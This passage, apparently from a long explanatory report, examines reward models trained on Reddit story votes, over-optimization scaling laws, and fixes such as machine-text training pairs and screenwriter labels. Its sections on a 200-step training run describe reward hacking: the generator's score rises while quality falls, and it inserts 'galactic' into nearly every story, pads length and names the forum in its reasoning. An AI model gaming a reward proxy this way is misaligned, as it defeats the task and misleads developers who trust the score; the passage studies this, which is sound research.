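The second measure of the models' stories was EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a benchmark by Samuel Paech, who also led the *Antislop* study. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times. The prompts test skills that are difficult for language models, such as humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual perspectives. Another language model grades each text against a written list of criteria, and the average grade is the tested model's score out of 100. Ling and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

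The benchmark also has a second score, an Elo rating like those used in chess, based on comparisons between different models' texts. Elo ratings and rubric scores can't be placed on one scale, but LLM Stats ranks both in the same list, with a Grok model at 1,721.9 and a Qwen model at 87.5%. When another story benchmark replaced its rubric with pairwise comparisons, Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* kept only the old scores because the new ones couldn't be combined with them.

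The table gives both measures for the original models and nine changed versions of each. Win rates are against the original model.

| Change to the model | Llama, win rate | Llama, rubric | Qwen, win rate | Qwen, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.20 | – | 31.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.70% | 30.47 | 45.15% | 22.32 |
| Direct preference optimization | 48.90% | 34.19 | 50.20% | 20.67 |
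| Self-play fine-tuning | 48.35% | 34.22 | 48.20% | 21.05 |
| Unlearning sycophancy, NPO | 68.75% | 42.56 | 57.25% | 34.14 |
| Unlearning sycophancy, SimNPO | 83.70% | 41.14 | 61.60% | 33.56 |
| Unlearning sycophancy, p-NPO | 88.20% | 41.99 | 70.45% | 34.23 |
| Control: unlearning ordinary answers | 4.50% | 20.27 | 46.15% | 18.28 |
| Control: unlearning in reverse | 14.35% | 11.34 | 53.10% | 22.24 |
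| Control: unlearning "safe" answers | 56.75% | 41.09 | 28.80% | 18.03 |

The three fine-tuning methods are other ways of reducing sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate non-sycophantic answers written by GPT-4o for the same 400 prompts. Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer those answers to sycophantic ones, without a separate reward model. Self-play fine-tuning is similar, but the model itself generates the sycophantic answers. NPO and SimNPO are earlier unlearning methods, and p-NPO is Ling and colleagues' own method.

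The two measures rank the changed models similarly. The rank correlation between the win rate and the rubric score is 0.92 for the nine Llama versions and 0.80 for the nine Qwen versions. All six models that unlearned sycophancy did better than the originals on both measures. Llama did much worse on both after it unlearned its own ordinary answers, so the vote-trained judge can detect when training badly damages a generator.

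The win rate and the rubric score differ on the size of the changes. With p-NPO, Llama wins 88.2% of comparisons, but its rubric score rises by only 1.79 points. NPO gives Llama the highest rubric score of all, but a win rate almost 20 points lower than with p-NPO. Supervised fine-tuning lowers Llama's rubric score by almost ten points, and direct preference optimization lowers Qwen's by a third, while the win rates stay close to 50%.

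### How often and by how much

Some disagreement between win rate and mean score is normal, because a win rate counts how often one generator does better, while a mean score also depends on how much better. Suppose a change to a generator adds one point to every story. Its win rate against the old version is 100%, and its mean rises by one point. Another change adds one point to four stories in five and takes 50 points from the fifth. Its win rate is 80%, but its mean falls by 9.2 points.

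To see whether this could explain the table, suppose both judges measured the same quality on comparable stories, and that the difference in quality within a pair is normally distributed with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. Then

$$W = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right).$$

For Llama with p-NPO, $\Delta$ is 1.79 and $W$ is 88.2%, which requires a $\tau$ of 1.5 points. For Llama with supervised fine-tuning, $\Delta$ is −9.73 and $W$ is 46.7%, which requires a $\tau$ of 118 points. That is impossible, because the standard deviation of the difference between two scores on a scale from 0 to 100 can't exceed 100.

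The two measures more likely respond to different things than reflect a lopsided distribution. Both figures would be right if supervised fine-tuning made about half of Llama's stories slightly better and the other half 18 points worse, but the other fine-tuning methods would need similar patterns in both models.

EQ-Bench uses its own prompts, so the stories were different, and a model whose writing became less humorous would lose more points there. The vote-trained judge's training data also included neither the writing prompts nor any machine-written stories.

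The fine-tuning examples may also explain the disagreement. Ling and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep its answers "neutral and professional", so models fine-tuned on them may write drier stories. Those stories may have lost points for dryness under the rubric but not from the vote-trained judge. If so, the judge failed to reflect the voters' preferences, because Fein and colleagues found that losing stories on the forum often felt dry. Grading the LitBench stories with the rubric as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges and how much from the prompts.

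The rubric scores can't show which measure is right, because they also come from a language model. An older Claude model performed at chance in Fein and colleagues' study of machine stories. Sonnet 4.5 may well be better, but its agreement with the vote-trained judge shows only that the two models respond to similar changes. Ling and colleagues didn't ask any readers to compare the stories.

### An earlier study that did ask people

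*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) had already used votes from r/WritingPrompts to score generators. Its reward model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, predicts a story's vote score directly from the prompt and the story. Each generator wrote four stories for each of 1,000 prompts, and the predicted scores were averaged for each generator. Because all the generators answer the same prompts, a prompt that tends to attract high votes raises every generator's mean.

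Raw vote scores were hard to learn from, since half the stories had a score of 2 or less and one had 23,079. Chung and colleagues therefore took logarithms repeatedly and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. With the function printed in their paper, going from a score of 1 to 2 covers about a third of the scale, nearly as much as going from 6 to 23,079. The reward model therefore learned a great deal from differences of a single vote. LitBench later required at least 10 upvotes to exclude such differences. On held-out human stories, the reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the votes.

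Stories by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other instruction-tuned models scored higher on average than the human stories. This could mean that vote-trained reward models favour machine writing, but it is hard to tell, because many of the human stories had received hardly any votes and GPT-4o's stories may really have been better.

Chung and colleagues trained their own generators on pairs of forum stories. They modified direct preference optimization to give more weight to a pair if its winning story is unlike the other replies to the prompt. The best of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored about the same as GPT-4o, and its stories varied almost as much as the human ones.

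Five of the study's authors then compared pairs of four-story sets without knowing which model had written them. Three of them judged each pair, choosing the set with the most interesting, highest-quality writing. The modified Llama model won 68% of the comparisons and GPT-4o won 24%, with the rest undecided. The reward model had given the two models' stories nearly equal scores.

The test was small and unusual. The evaluators read summaries, so they couldn't judge the prose, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.31 on a scale similar to $\kappa$. They were also the study's authors, so they may have recognized the more varied sets as their own model's.

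The two results needn't conflict, because the evaluators looked for the best writing in each set, while the reward model's result was a mean. If quality is normally distributed, the best of four stories is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. So if two generators have the same mean but one has twice the spread, its best story will be better on average. A writer who asks for four drafts and keeps one would want that generator, but the two would tie in a comparison of mean scores.

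## What happens when a generator is trained on the score

In best-of-n selection, the generator writes $n$ stories for a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself so that high-scoring stories become more likely. Both methods favor stories that score well, including some that do so only because the reward model is wrong about them, and they produce more of these errors as $n$ grows or training continues.

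### Keeping the best of n drafts

Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved a generator by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original generator writes story $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the new one writes it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is the average log ratio over the stories that the new generator writes. The unit is the nat, and 0 means no change. At 3 nats, a typical story from the new generator is about 20 times as likely as it was before.

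For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's possible output for a prompt that scores lower than a given draft. For a random draft, all values of $u$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the best of $n$ drafts, the density at $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ drafts can be the best one and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

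$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4 drafts and 3.17 nats for the best of 64.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. A generator that writes only "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, can't move by more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts it produces. The formula is nearly exact when the same draft is very unlikely to appear twice, which is true of stories several hundred words long.

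The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. A reward model that scored stories by a meaningless rule would also move the generator by 3.17 nats at $n = 64$, so the divergence measures how much selection occurred, not whether the selection improved the stories.

According to Beirami and colleagues, when a reward model selects the best of $n$ drafts, the probability that it ranks the selected story above a random draft is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 98.5% for the best of 64. Readers would agree much less often. In the study by Fein and colleagues, they chose the top story over the bottom one 56.4% of the time. Under the assumptions used earlier to illustrate that study, they would choose the top story over a random draft about 53% of the time, whether there were 64 stories per prompt or only three.

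Best-of-n selection can make a feature at most $n$ times as common as it was. If one draft in 1,000 contains a certain word, at most 6.4% of stories chosen as the best of 64 drafts will contain it.

### Training on groups of stories

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each training step starts from the generator that the previous step produced. Researchers call the generator the policy while it is changing in this way. A common method is group relative policy optimization. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ stories, and the reward model gives story $y_i$ a score $r_i$. The advantage of a story is its score minus the group's average:

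$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g.$$

Training then moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

which makes stories with a positive advantage more likely and stories with a negative advantage less likely.

Subtracting the average suits a Bradley-Terry model, whose scores are comparable only between stories for the same prompt. If all the stories for one prompt score 5 points too high, their advantages stay the same, but an error that affects only some of those stories changes the advantages.

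Suppose the policy writes four stories about a lost dog. The reward model scores three of them exactly as readers would. In the other, story C, the dog turns out to be holding the galaxy together, and the reward model adds 1.2 points for that ending that no reader would add.

| Story | Value to readers | Score | Correct advantage | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
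| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Training reinforces story C the most, even though it is the worst of the four. Story B is better than average, but training makes it less likely because C's extra points raised the average score above B's.

If this happens in many groups, the policy will eventually write the cosmic ending every time. All four stories then get the extra 1.2 points, and the advantages return to their correct values. Training again favors better stories over worse ones, but it doesn't discourage the ending because no story without it is left for comparison. The stories are no better, but their average score is 1.2 points higher than it would be without the ending.

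The original version of the method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the stories in a group are nearly identical, this turns tiny differences in score into full-sized updates. Baldo and colleagues, who trained a generator on LitBench's reward model, left out the division.

### The over-optimization curve

An unreliable score doesn't by itself make stories worse. Suppose again that each score is a story's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and that $s$ is the standard deviation of quality divided by that of the errors. A story whose score is one point above average is then on average

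$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

points better than average. A reward model that gets 78% of random pairs right has an $s$ of 1.21, so each extra point of score brings 0.59 points of quality. At 54% accuracy, the figure is only 0.016. Selecting for the score is then nearly useless, but it never does harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this argument to show that a fall in quality needs another cause. They think the main cause is that optimization produces texts outside the range the reward model was trained on. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit, although extra length eventually stops helping.

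Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments for their experiment than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of texts, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a generator against the smaller models, using both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. As the smaller models' scores for the resulting texts kept rising, the gold model's scores first rose and then fell, a decline known as over-optimization.

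With $d = \sqrt{D}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain over the original generator, $\alpha$ describes how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the harm builds up. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n selection and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With best-of-n selection, the gain falls back to zero when $d$ is twice its value at the peak, which is four times the divergence. With reinforcement learning, this happens when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Beyond that point, the generator is worse than the original.

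Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gain, so the two methods can over-optimize by different amounts at the same divergence.

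Direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from methods of this kind, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

How far a developer can safely go also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the largest possible gain:

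$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{D, \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the chance that a given response in them is relevant to a new prompt. More optimization stops helping once $D$ reaches about $\log(pM)$. To test how the gain depends on $M$, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the best gains closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. By the square-root rule, doubling LitBench's 43,827 pairs would raise the largest possible gain by only about 3%.

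If all of LitBench's pairs were relevant to every prompt, the limit on $D$ would be $\log 43{,}827$, or 10.7 nats, far more than the 3.17 nats of best-of-64 selection. If only one response in 1,000 were relevant, the limit would be $\log 43.8$, or 3.8 nats. Nobody has measured $p$ for forum stories, so these figures show only how much the limit depends on $p$.

A vote-trained reward model probably leaves less room for optimization than either study suggests. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both trained their reward models on texts from the kind of generator they then optimized, so those models started with familiar material. A reward model trained on human stories is outside its training data from the first machine draft. Training the generator then moves its drafts further from that data, and *POLARIS* (2026), a study of long-form fiction, gives this as a reason why trained reward models can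 become outdated.

### Two hundred steps on LitBench's score

Baldo and colleagues tested this on stories in October 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open, already post-trained model with 35 billion parameters, using only the score from LitBench's 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the reward. They used the 12,414 different prompts in LitBench's training set. The reward model had already been trained on human stories for these prompts, which should have made its task easier.

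At each of 200 steps, the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or 512 stories per step and 102,400 in total. The run used at most 6,400 different prompts, about half of those available.

The reward rose steadily and averaged 12.19 over the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200. To see whether the stories were really improving, Baldo and colleagues also scored checkpoints on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, the rubric benchmark that Ling and colleagues had used, with the language model GLM 5.2 as the grader:

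| Point in the run | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 58.9 |
| Average of checkpoints from steps 150 to 200 | 56.0 |
| Step 200 | 54.8 |

The score fell 4.1 points from its peak while the reward was still rising, the pattern Gao and colleagues described. The printed results show that training went on too long. They don't include the untrained model's score, so we can't tell whether the final generator was worse than the one Baldo and colleagues started with.

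Part of the drop may be noise. Each score comes from 96 stories, and the best checkpoint is the highest of many scores, so luck probably raised its score. Baldo and colleagues report one reward-only run on stories, with no margin of error. The average over the last 50 steps, which luck affects less than any single checkpoint's score, is 2.9 points below the peak.

The larger uncertainty is what the score measures. GLM 5.2 graded every story, and Baldo and colleagues report no ratings by human readers. A generator that had specialized in forum stories might lose points on EQ-Bench's prompts and still please forum readers. The run therefore doesn't measure how forum readers would vote on the final stories, which is what the reward is meant to predict.

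Baldo and colleagues did check the grader in a parallel experiment, in which they trained a model to act as a clinical counselor. Its reward model had learned from the judgments of clinical psychologists, and its benchmark, MindEval, rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. Three language models graded the same conversations:

| Grader | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
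| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 |

All three found a decline, so it wasn't a quirk of GLM 5.2. The stories had no such check, but the counseling result is still relevant to them. It shows that a reward model trained on expert opinion can fail in the same way, so the trouble can't all come from Reddit's voters.

### One theme for every prompt

The stories changed much more noticeably than the benchmark score. After training, Baldo and colleagues had the generator write stories for the 971 prompts in LitBench's test set, none of which it had trained on. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about.

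EQ-Bench can miss most of this problem because its grader, like the reward model, scores one story at a time, and a setting among the stars doesn't make a single story worse. The 4.1-point drop therefore probably understates how much the stories would disappoint someone who read many of them.

The training method favours habits that work on any prompt. The policy was trained on most prompts at most once, so anything it learned about how to answer a particular prompt came from a single group of 16 stories. A habit that raised the score on every prompt could be reinforced in all 6,400 groups, even if it started out rare. If one story in 100 uses a word, about 15% of groups, or about five per step, contain at least one story with it. If those stories tend to score above their group's average, the word becomes more common and appears in more groups. The pressure disappears only when every story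 in a group has the word, and by then no group contains a story without it.

This account is an inference from how the method works, since Baldo and colleagues didn't trace how the word "galactic" spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and the word's spread would be a simple case to try it on.

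The counseling model developed a similar habit. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

### The forum's name in the reasoning

The policy writes out its reasoning before it starts a story. The reward model scores only the story, but the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%.

The reward can change the reasoning because each update applies to everything the policy wrote, including the text before the story. If reasoning that mentions the forum tends to come before high-scoring stories, training makes both more common.

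There are two plausible reasons for that association. Naming the forum may lead the policy to write more like a forum author, and so earn a higher score from a model trained on forum votes. Or the mention may have no effect on the story and have spread only because it appeared in traces that succeeded for other reasons. A simple test would be to tell the untrained model that its story is for r/WritingPrompts and see whether the score rises.

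If the first explanation is right, the policy found a description of the audience that the reward model represents. That wouldn't be a fault in itself, because the votes came from that audience.

### Fifteen bad habits

For a more detailed picture, Baldo and colleagues used a second run, in which a language model looked for faults in high-scoring stories so that training could penalize them. It found 15 recurring behaviours. Baldo and colleagues then had a judge check the reward-only stories for all 15. These are the main ones, with the step of the second run at which each was first added to the list:

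| Behaviour | What happens in the story | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other | 10 |
| Garbled fragments | Malformed words or stray Chinese characters interrupt English sentences | 15 |
| Excessive length | The story runs past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues | 25 |
| Cosmic scale | A modest premise grows until a planet or all of Hell is at stake | 40 |
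| Sentimental epilogue | Reflective paragraphs repeat the themes after the plot has ended | 50 |
| Philosophical dialogue | Characters deliver long lectures in place of action | 55 |
| Instant conversion | An opponent adopts the hero's views after one short speech | 95 |
| Changing names | A character or brand gets a different name partway through | 110 |
| Hidden heroism | A late twist reveals that the hero's harmful act really saved many lives | 135 |
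| Stacked revelations | Each explanation leads at once to another, long after the idea is clear | 180 |

The step numbers are weak evidence of which behaviour developed first, because the language model searched only every five steps and could add at most one behaviour each time. The list may also be incomplete for the reward-only run, which could have developed habits that never appeared in the run with penalties.

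The written results don't give the rate of each behaviour in the reward-only stories. They give totals for counseling, where over 90% of the reward-only replies had at least one of the 20 behaviours found for that task. The average reply had more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training. Those totals may not hold for the stories, where both the behaviours and the reward model are different.

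### Exaggerated taste and plain error

Several of these habits look like exaggerations of what won votes on the forum. Fein and colleagues found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, and the trained generator wrote late twists that reversed the meaning of the plot, or one revelation after another. Voters favoured inner reflection and warm family scenes, and the generator added paragraphs of sentimental reflection after the story had ended. Voters also favoured stories about how a reality-altering event affects someone, which could indirectly explain the cosmic scale of the generator's stories.

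Forum voters probably like plot twists and similar devices only up to a limit that the reward model never learned. Few forum authors write four twists in a row, so the votes contain little evidence that the fourth is worse than the first. A reward model that gives points for each twist would score the forum's stories roughly correctly but badly overrate stories from a generator trained on its score.

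Length fits this explanation especially well. LitBench balanced story lengths, but this removed the advantage of longer stories only up to its limit of roughly 1,500 words. It doesn't determine how the model scores a story of 2,500 words, which has room for more twists and reflection.

Other reward models for writing have caused the same problem. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained two copies of a Qwen base model with reinforcement learning, one on a scalar reward model and the other on a generative reward model. The copy trained on the scalar model wrote answers that were 45% longer on average, with about seven times as much unnecessary explanation and praise of its own work. The training algorithms also differed, so the type of reward model may not be the only cause.

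Popular taste is unlikely to explain the garbled fragments or the characters whose names change halfway through. One sentence that Baldo and colleagues quote breaks off into Chinese in the middle of a phrase about people's backs. Popular forum stories seldom contain such mistakes, so the votes did little to train the reward model to lower a story's score for them. Chen and colleagues' early vote-trained model had the same weakness until they added broken stories to its training data.

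The garbled text may not have raised the stories' scores. A fragment that doesn't lower a story's score can survive in a draft that scores well for other reasons, and the language model that compiled the list had scores only for whole stories. Comparing the score of a garbled story with that of a corrected copy would show whether the fragments raised the score or had no effect on it.

Philosophical dialogue is a different case, because exposition through dialogue counted against a story in Fein and colleagues' analysis of the votes, as did long passages of world-building. Yet the generator wrote lectures in dialogue form, and in another of the 15 behaviours it dropped the plot to describe the growth of a worldwide movement over decades. The generator may already have had the habit of lecturing, since Russell and colleagues found that machine stories use dialogue for philosophical debate more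 often than human ones. Training could have made the habit more common if lectures tended to appear with something else that scored well, such as inner reflection. The reward model may also have learned the voters' dislike of such passages too weakly to prevent them.

It is harder to say whether "galactic" raised scores because voters liked it or because the reward model was wrong. Science fiction is common enough on the forum that the word must occur in some of LitBench's training stories, and researchers could check whether those stories won more often than their rivals. If they did, training turned a real but mild preference into a rule for every story. If they did no better than average, the extra points came from the reward model's error. Replacing the word in finished stories and scoring them again would show whether the word itself raised the score or only accompanied a theme that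 did.

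## Ways to make the reward hold up on machine stories

Fein and colleagues trained their reward model only on human stories, so the most obvious fix is to add machine stories to the training data. Researchers have also tried labels from professional writers, penalties that correct the reward during generator training, and methods that change the generator without using a vote-based score. Only Baldo and colleagues tested their fix on LitBench's reward model. The other studies used different reward models and generators, so they are weaker evidence of what would help a reward model trained on votes.

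### Machine text in the training pairs

Xia and colleagues trained their reward model, StoryReward, on human stories from WritingPrompts and the Chinese website Douban, and on stories written by language models. They describe the dataset as roughly 100,000 pairs, though their dataset statistics list 93,729.

| Method | Pairs | Story labelled better | Story labelled worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership counts | About 6,000 | Human story with more readers | Human story with fewer readers |
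| Rewriting | About 30,000 | Human story | The same story, partly rewritten by a language model |
| Guided continuation | About 10,000 | Machine story based on human text | Machine story written without that text |
| Model labels | The rest, about half | Machine story that a larger model picked or wrote | Another machine story |

Only the readership pairs are based on what readers did. Stories on Douban aren't written to shared prompts, so Xia and colleagues paired stories from the same genre or the same author's column and had GPT-4o invent a premise that could have led to both. A readership count is a weaker signal than a vote because it includes people who opened a story and disliked it.

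For the rewriting pairs, a language model changed one part of a human story, such as the ending. Xia and colleagues describe the results as deliberately flawed, with altered motives or broken logic, but several of their published instructions ask for improvements, such as more poetic prose or more of the characters' inner conflict. Labeling these rewrites as worse is correct only if a language model makes a human story worse even when told to improve it. They checked this assumption on only 20 samples. If it is right, training on these pairs can lower the weight of the embellished passage's features, because the passage appears on only one side of the pair. Forum votes don't provide such pairs.

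Both stories in each pair of guided continuations are machine-written. Xia and colleagues turned to these pairs after simpler ones, with a human story as the winner and a machine story as the loser, had produced a reward model that averaged below 30% on StoryRMB. The Bradley-Terry loss may explain the low score, since the model learns little from pairs it already gets right by a wide margin. If a superficial feature such as punctuation distinguishes the human text, the model soon gives the human story a 99% chance of winning, and each further pair then moves the weights a fiftieth as much as at the start. Training nearly stops before the model has learned anything about good stories. Xia and colleagues observed this rapid convergence. The shortcut also failed to carry over to new stories, since a model that reliably recognized the human stories in StoryRMB would have scored 58.7%, not below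 30%.

When trained on the full mixture of pairs, the StoryReward model built on Qwen3-8B gets 75.0% of StoryRMB's sets right, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B without this training and 66.3% for GPT-4o. Training raises the Llama 3.1 8B version from 24.3% to 61.4%, still below GPT-4o.

To see which pairs mattered, Xia and colleagues replaced each of the first three kinds in turn with the same number of pairs in which the larger model's story counts as better. Accuracy fell to 73.9% without the readership pairs, 72.8% without the guided continuations and 69.9% without the rewrites. Such results vary by about 1.3 points by chance, so the readership pairs made no clear difference, though there were only 6,000 of them. Even the weakest version scored 16 points higher than the untrained Qwen, so much of the improvement could come from the pairs that language models labelled, which stayed in the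 data throughout. Language models also helped to label the benchmark, so part of the 75.0% may reflect agreement between language models.

StoryReward does better than earlier reward models on sets with a human story, so the new data seems to have reduced the bias toward machine stories, to the extent that StoryRMB's labels are right. It lags on sets where all four stories are machine-written. Xia and colleagues suggest that it still has trouble picking the best of several good, similar stories.

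### Picking one draft out of sixteen

In best-of-n selection, a reward model chooses among several stories that a language model wrote for the same premise. Xia and colleagues tested reward models on this task against human rankings. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Each reward model then chose one story per premise, and the model whose choice ranked higher won the comparison. StoryReward's choice ranked below the other reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases.

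If two models each chose one of the 16 stories at random, they would pick the same one 1 time in 16, and each would lose 46.9% of the comparisons. With 100 premises, the standard error is about 5 points, so a loss rate under 30% is very unlikely to be luck. But it doesn't show how good StoryReward's choices were, because several general reward models do worse than chance on StoryRMB, and a model can beat them without being very accurate. The average rank of its choices would be more informative, since it could be compared with the 8.5 out of 16 expected from random choice. Even so, this is better evidence than LitBench's study with crowd workers, because people ranked every draft and all the drafts came from one generator.

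StoryReward may also have acquired a new weakness. Xia and colleagues measured how uneven the sentence lengths were in the stories it chose, using the kurtosis

$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

where $X$ is the length of a sentence, $\mu$ the average length and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. $K$ is high if a few sentences are far longer or shorter than the rest. It was 12% higher in StoryReward's choices than in the benchmark's correct stories. Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward treats uneven sentences as a sign of quality because human stories contain them.

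If a reward model favors stories with one enormous sentence, selecting from 16 drafts can exploit that habit only to a limited extent, but reinforcement learning could teach a generator to put such a sentence into every story. Xia and colleagues used StoryReward only for selection, so over-optimization remains untested. Like any model that scores one story at a time, StoryReward also can't detect repetition across prompts.

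### Screenwriters' labels and written reasoning

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba changed both the labels and the form of the reward model. Their generative model takes in character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next events and two possible continuations. It writes an analysis and then names the better continuation.

Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs but gave no reasons, so Li, Lei and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate them. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. They trained the reward model to imitate the reasoning for the remaining 1,400 or so pairs, roughly a third of the total. They then applied reinforcement learning to the other screenwriter pairs and to additional pairs on which several language models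 agreed. The reward was +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for any other verdict. This second stage can strengthen reasoning that leads to the right answer, whether or not it resembles Gemini's.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, was right on 68.3% of 500 other pairs labelled by screenwriters, up from 63.1% before the reinforcement learning. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size 54.1%.

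LitBench gave the opposite result, since its best Bradley-Terry model reached 78% and written reasoning lowered the accuracy of its generative models. But the two studies differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | LitBench | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Complete human stories | Continuations that follow an outline |
| Labels | Reddit votes | Screenwriters' choices and verdicts shared by several language models |
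| Source of the reasoning | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, filtered by the screenwriters' choices |
| Training on the reasoning | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Largest reasoning model | About 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 72% to 74% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry accuracy | 78% | 54.1% |

The outline may help explain the difference, because a judge that reasons step by step can check whether a continuation includes the planned events and keeps the characters consistent. A short story for a Reddit prompt gives it much less to check. Reinforcement learning also added about five points, and LitBench's reasoning models had no such training.

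Alibaba's Bradley-Terry model is also a weak standard of comparison, because it is unclear how many of the screenwriters' choices it was trained on. Li, Lei and colleagues credit the screenwriters with annotating the preference data in their main text, but write in an appendix that language models annotated it for both of their reward models. LitBench's Bradley-Terry model was trained on 43,827 pairs of votes. Li, Lei and colleagues also report no generative model that answers without reasoning, so only Fein and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by itself.

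Two benchmarks of machine-written text don't settle whether generative reward models judge writing better than scalar ones. In *Beyond Correctness*, the 81.8% for generative reward models that write out their reasoning comes from a single model on the English pairs. Two others of the same kind scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and the best scalar model scored 62.6%. The 52.7% average for scalar models is also doubtful, because two of the four have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to different preferences, one scalar model's accuracy rose from 65.9% on reasoning tasks to 67.7% on writing. A generative model's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 65.7% to 62.4%, possibly because the writing responses were long, averaging 1,454 tokens.

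Li, Lei and colleagues then used their reward model to train a story generator, starting from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a large amount of fiction, including about 5,000 excerpts from published novels with matching outlines. For reinforcement learning, they turned comparisons into rewards for single drafts by choosing one draft at random from each group as the reference. Every other draft earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This avoids comparing every pair of drafts, but the rewards depend on which draft is the reference. If it is the best one, all the others earn −1, even if some are better than others.

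People then compared the generator's continuations with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A generator trained in the standard way on the Bradley-Terry model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Part of the advantage in the second row comes from a training change that gives more weight to confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers. When Li, Lei and colleagues made the same change for both reward models, the generator trained on the generative reward model still won 62.7% of comparisons.

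These are human judgments of a generator after reinforcement learning, a kind of evidence Baldo and colleagues don't have for stories. They support the view that labels from professionals, combined with a judge trained to explain its verdicts, can give a useful reward for machine text. But they come from one point in training, so they don't show whether quality would have fallen if training had continued. Comparing one pair of continuations at a time also can't show whether the generator repeats itself across prompts.

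### Penalties that follow the generator

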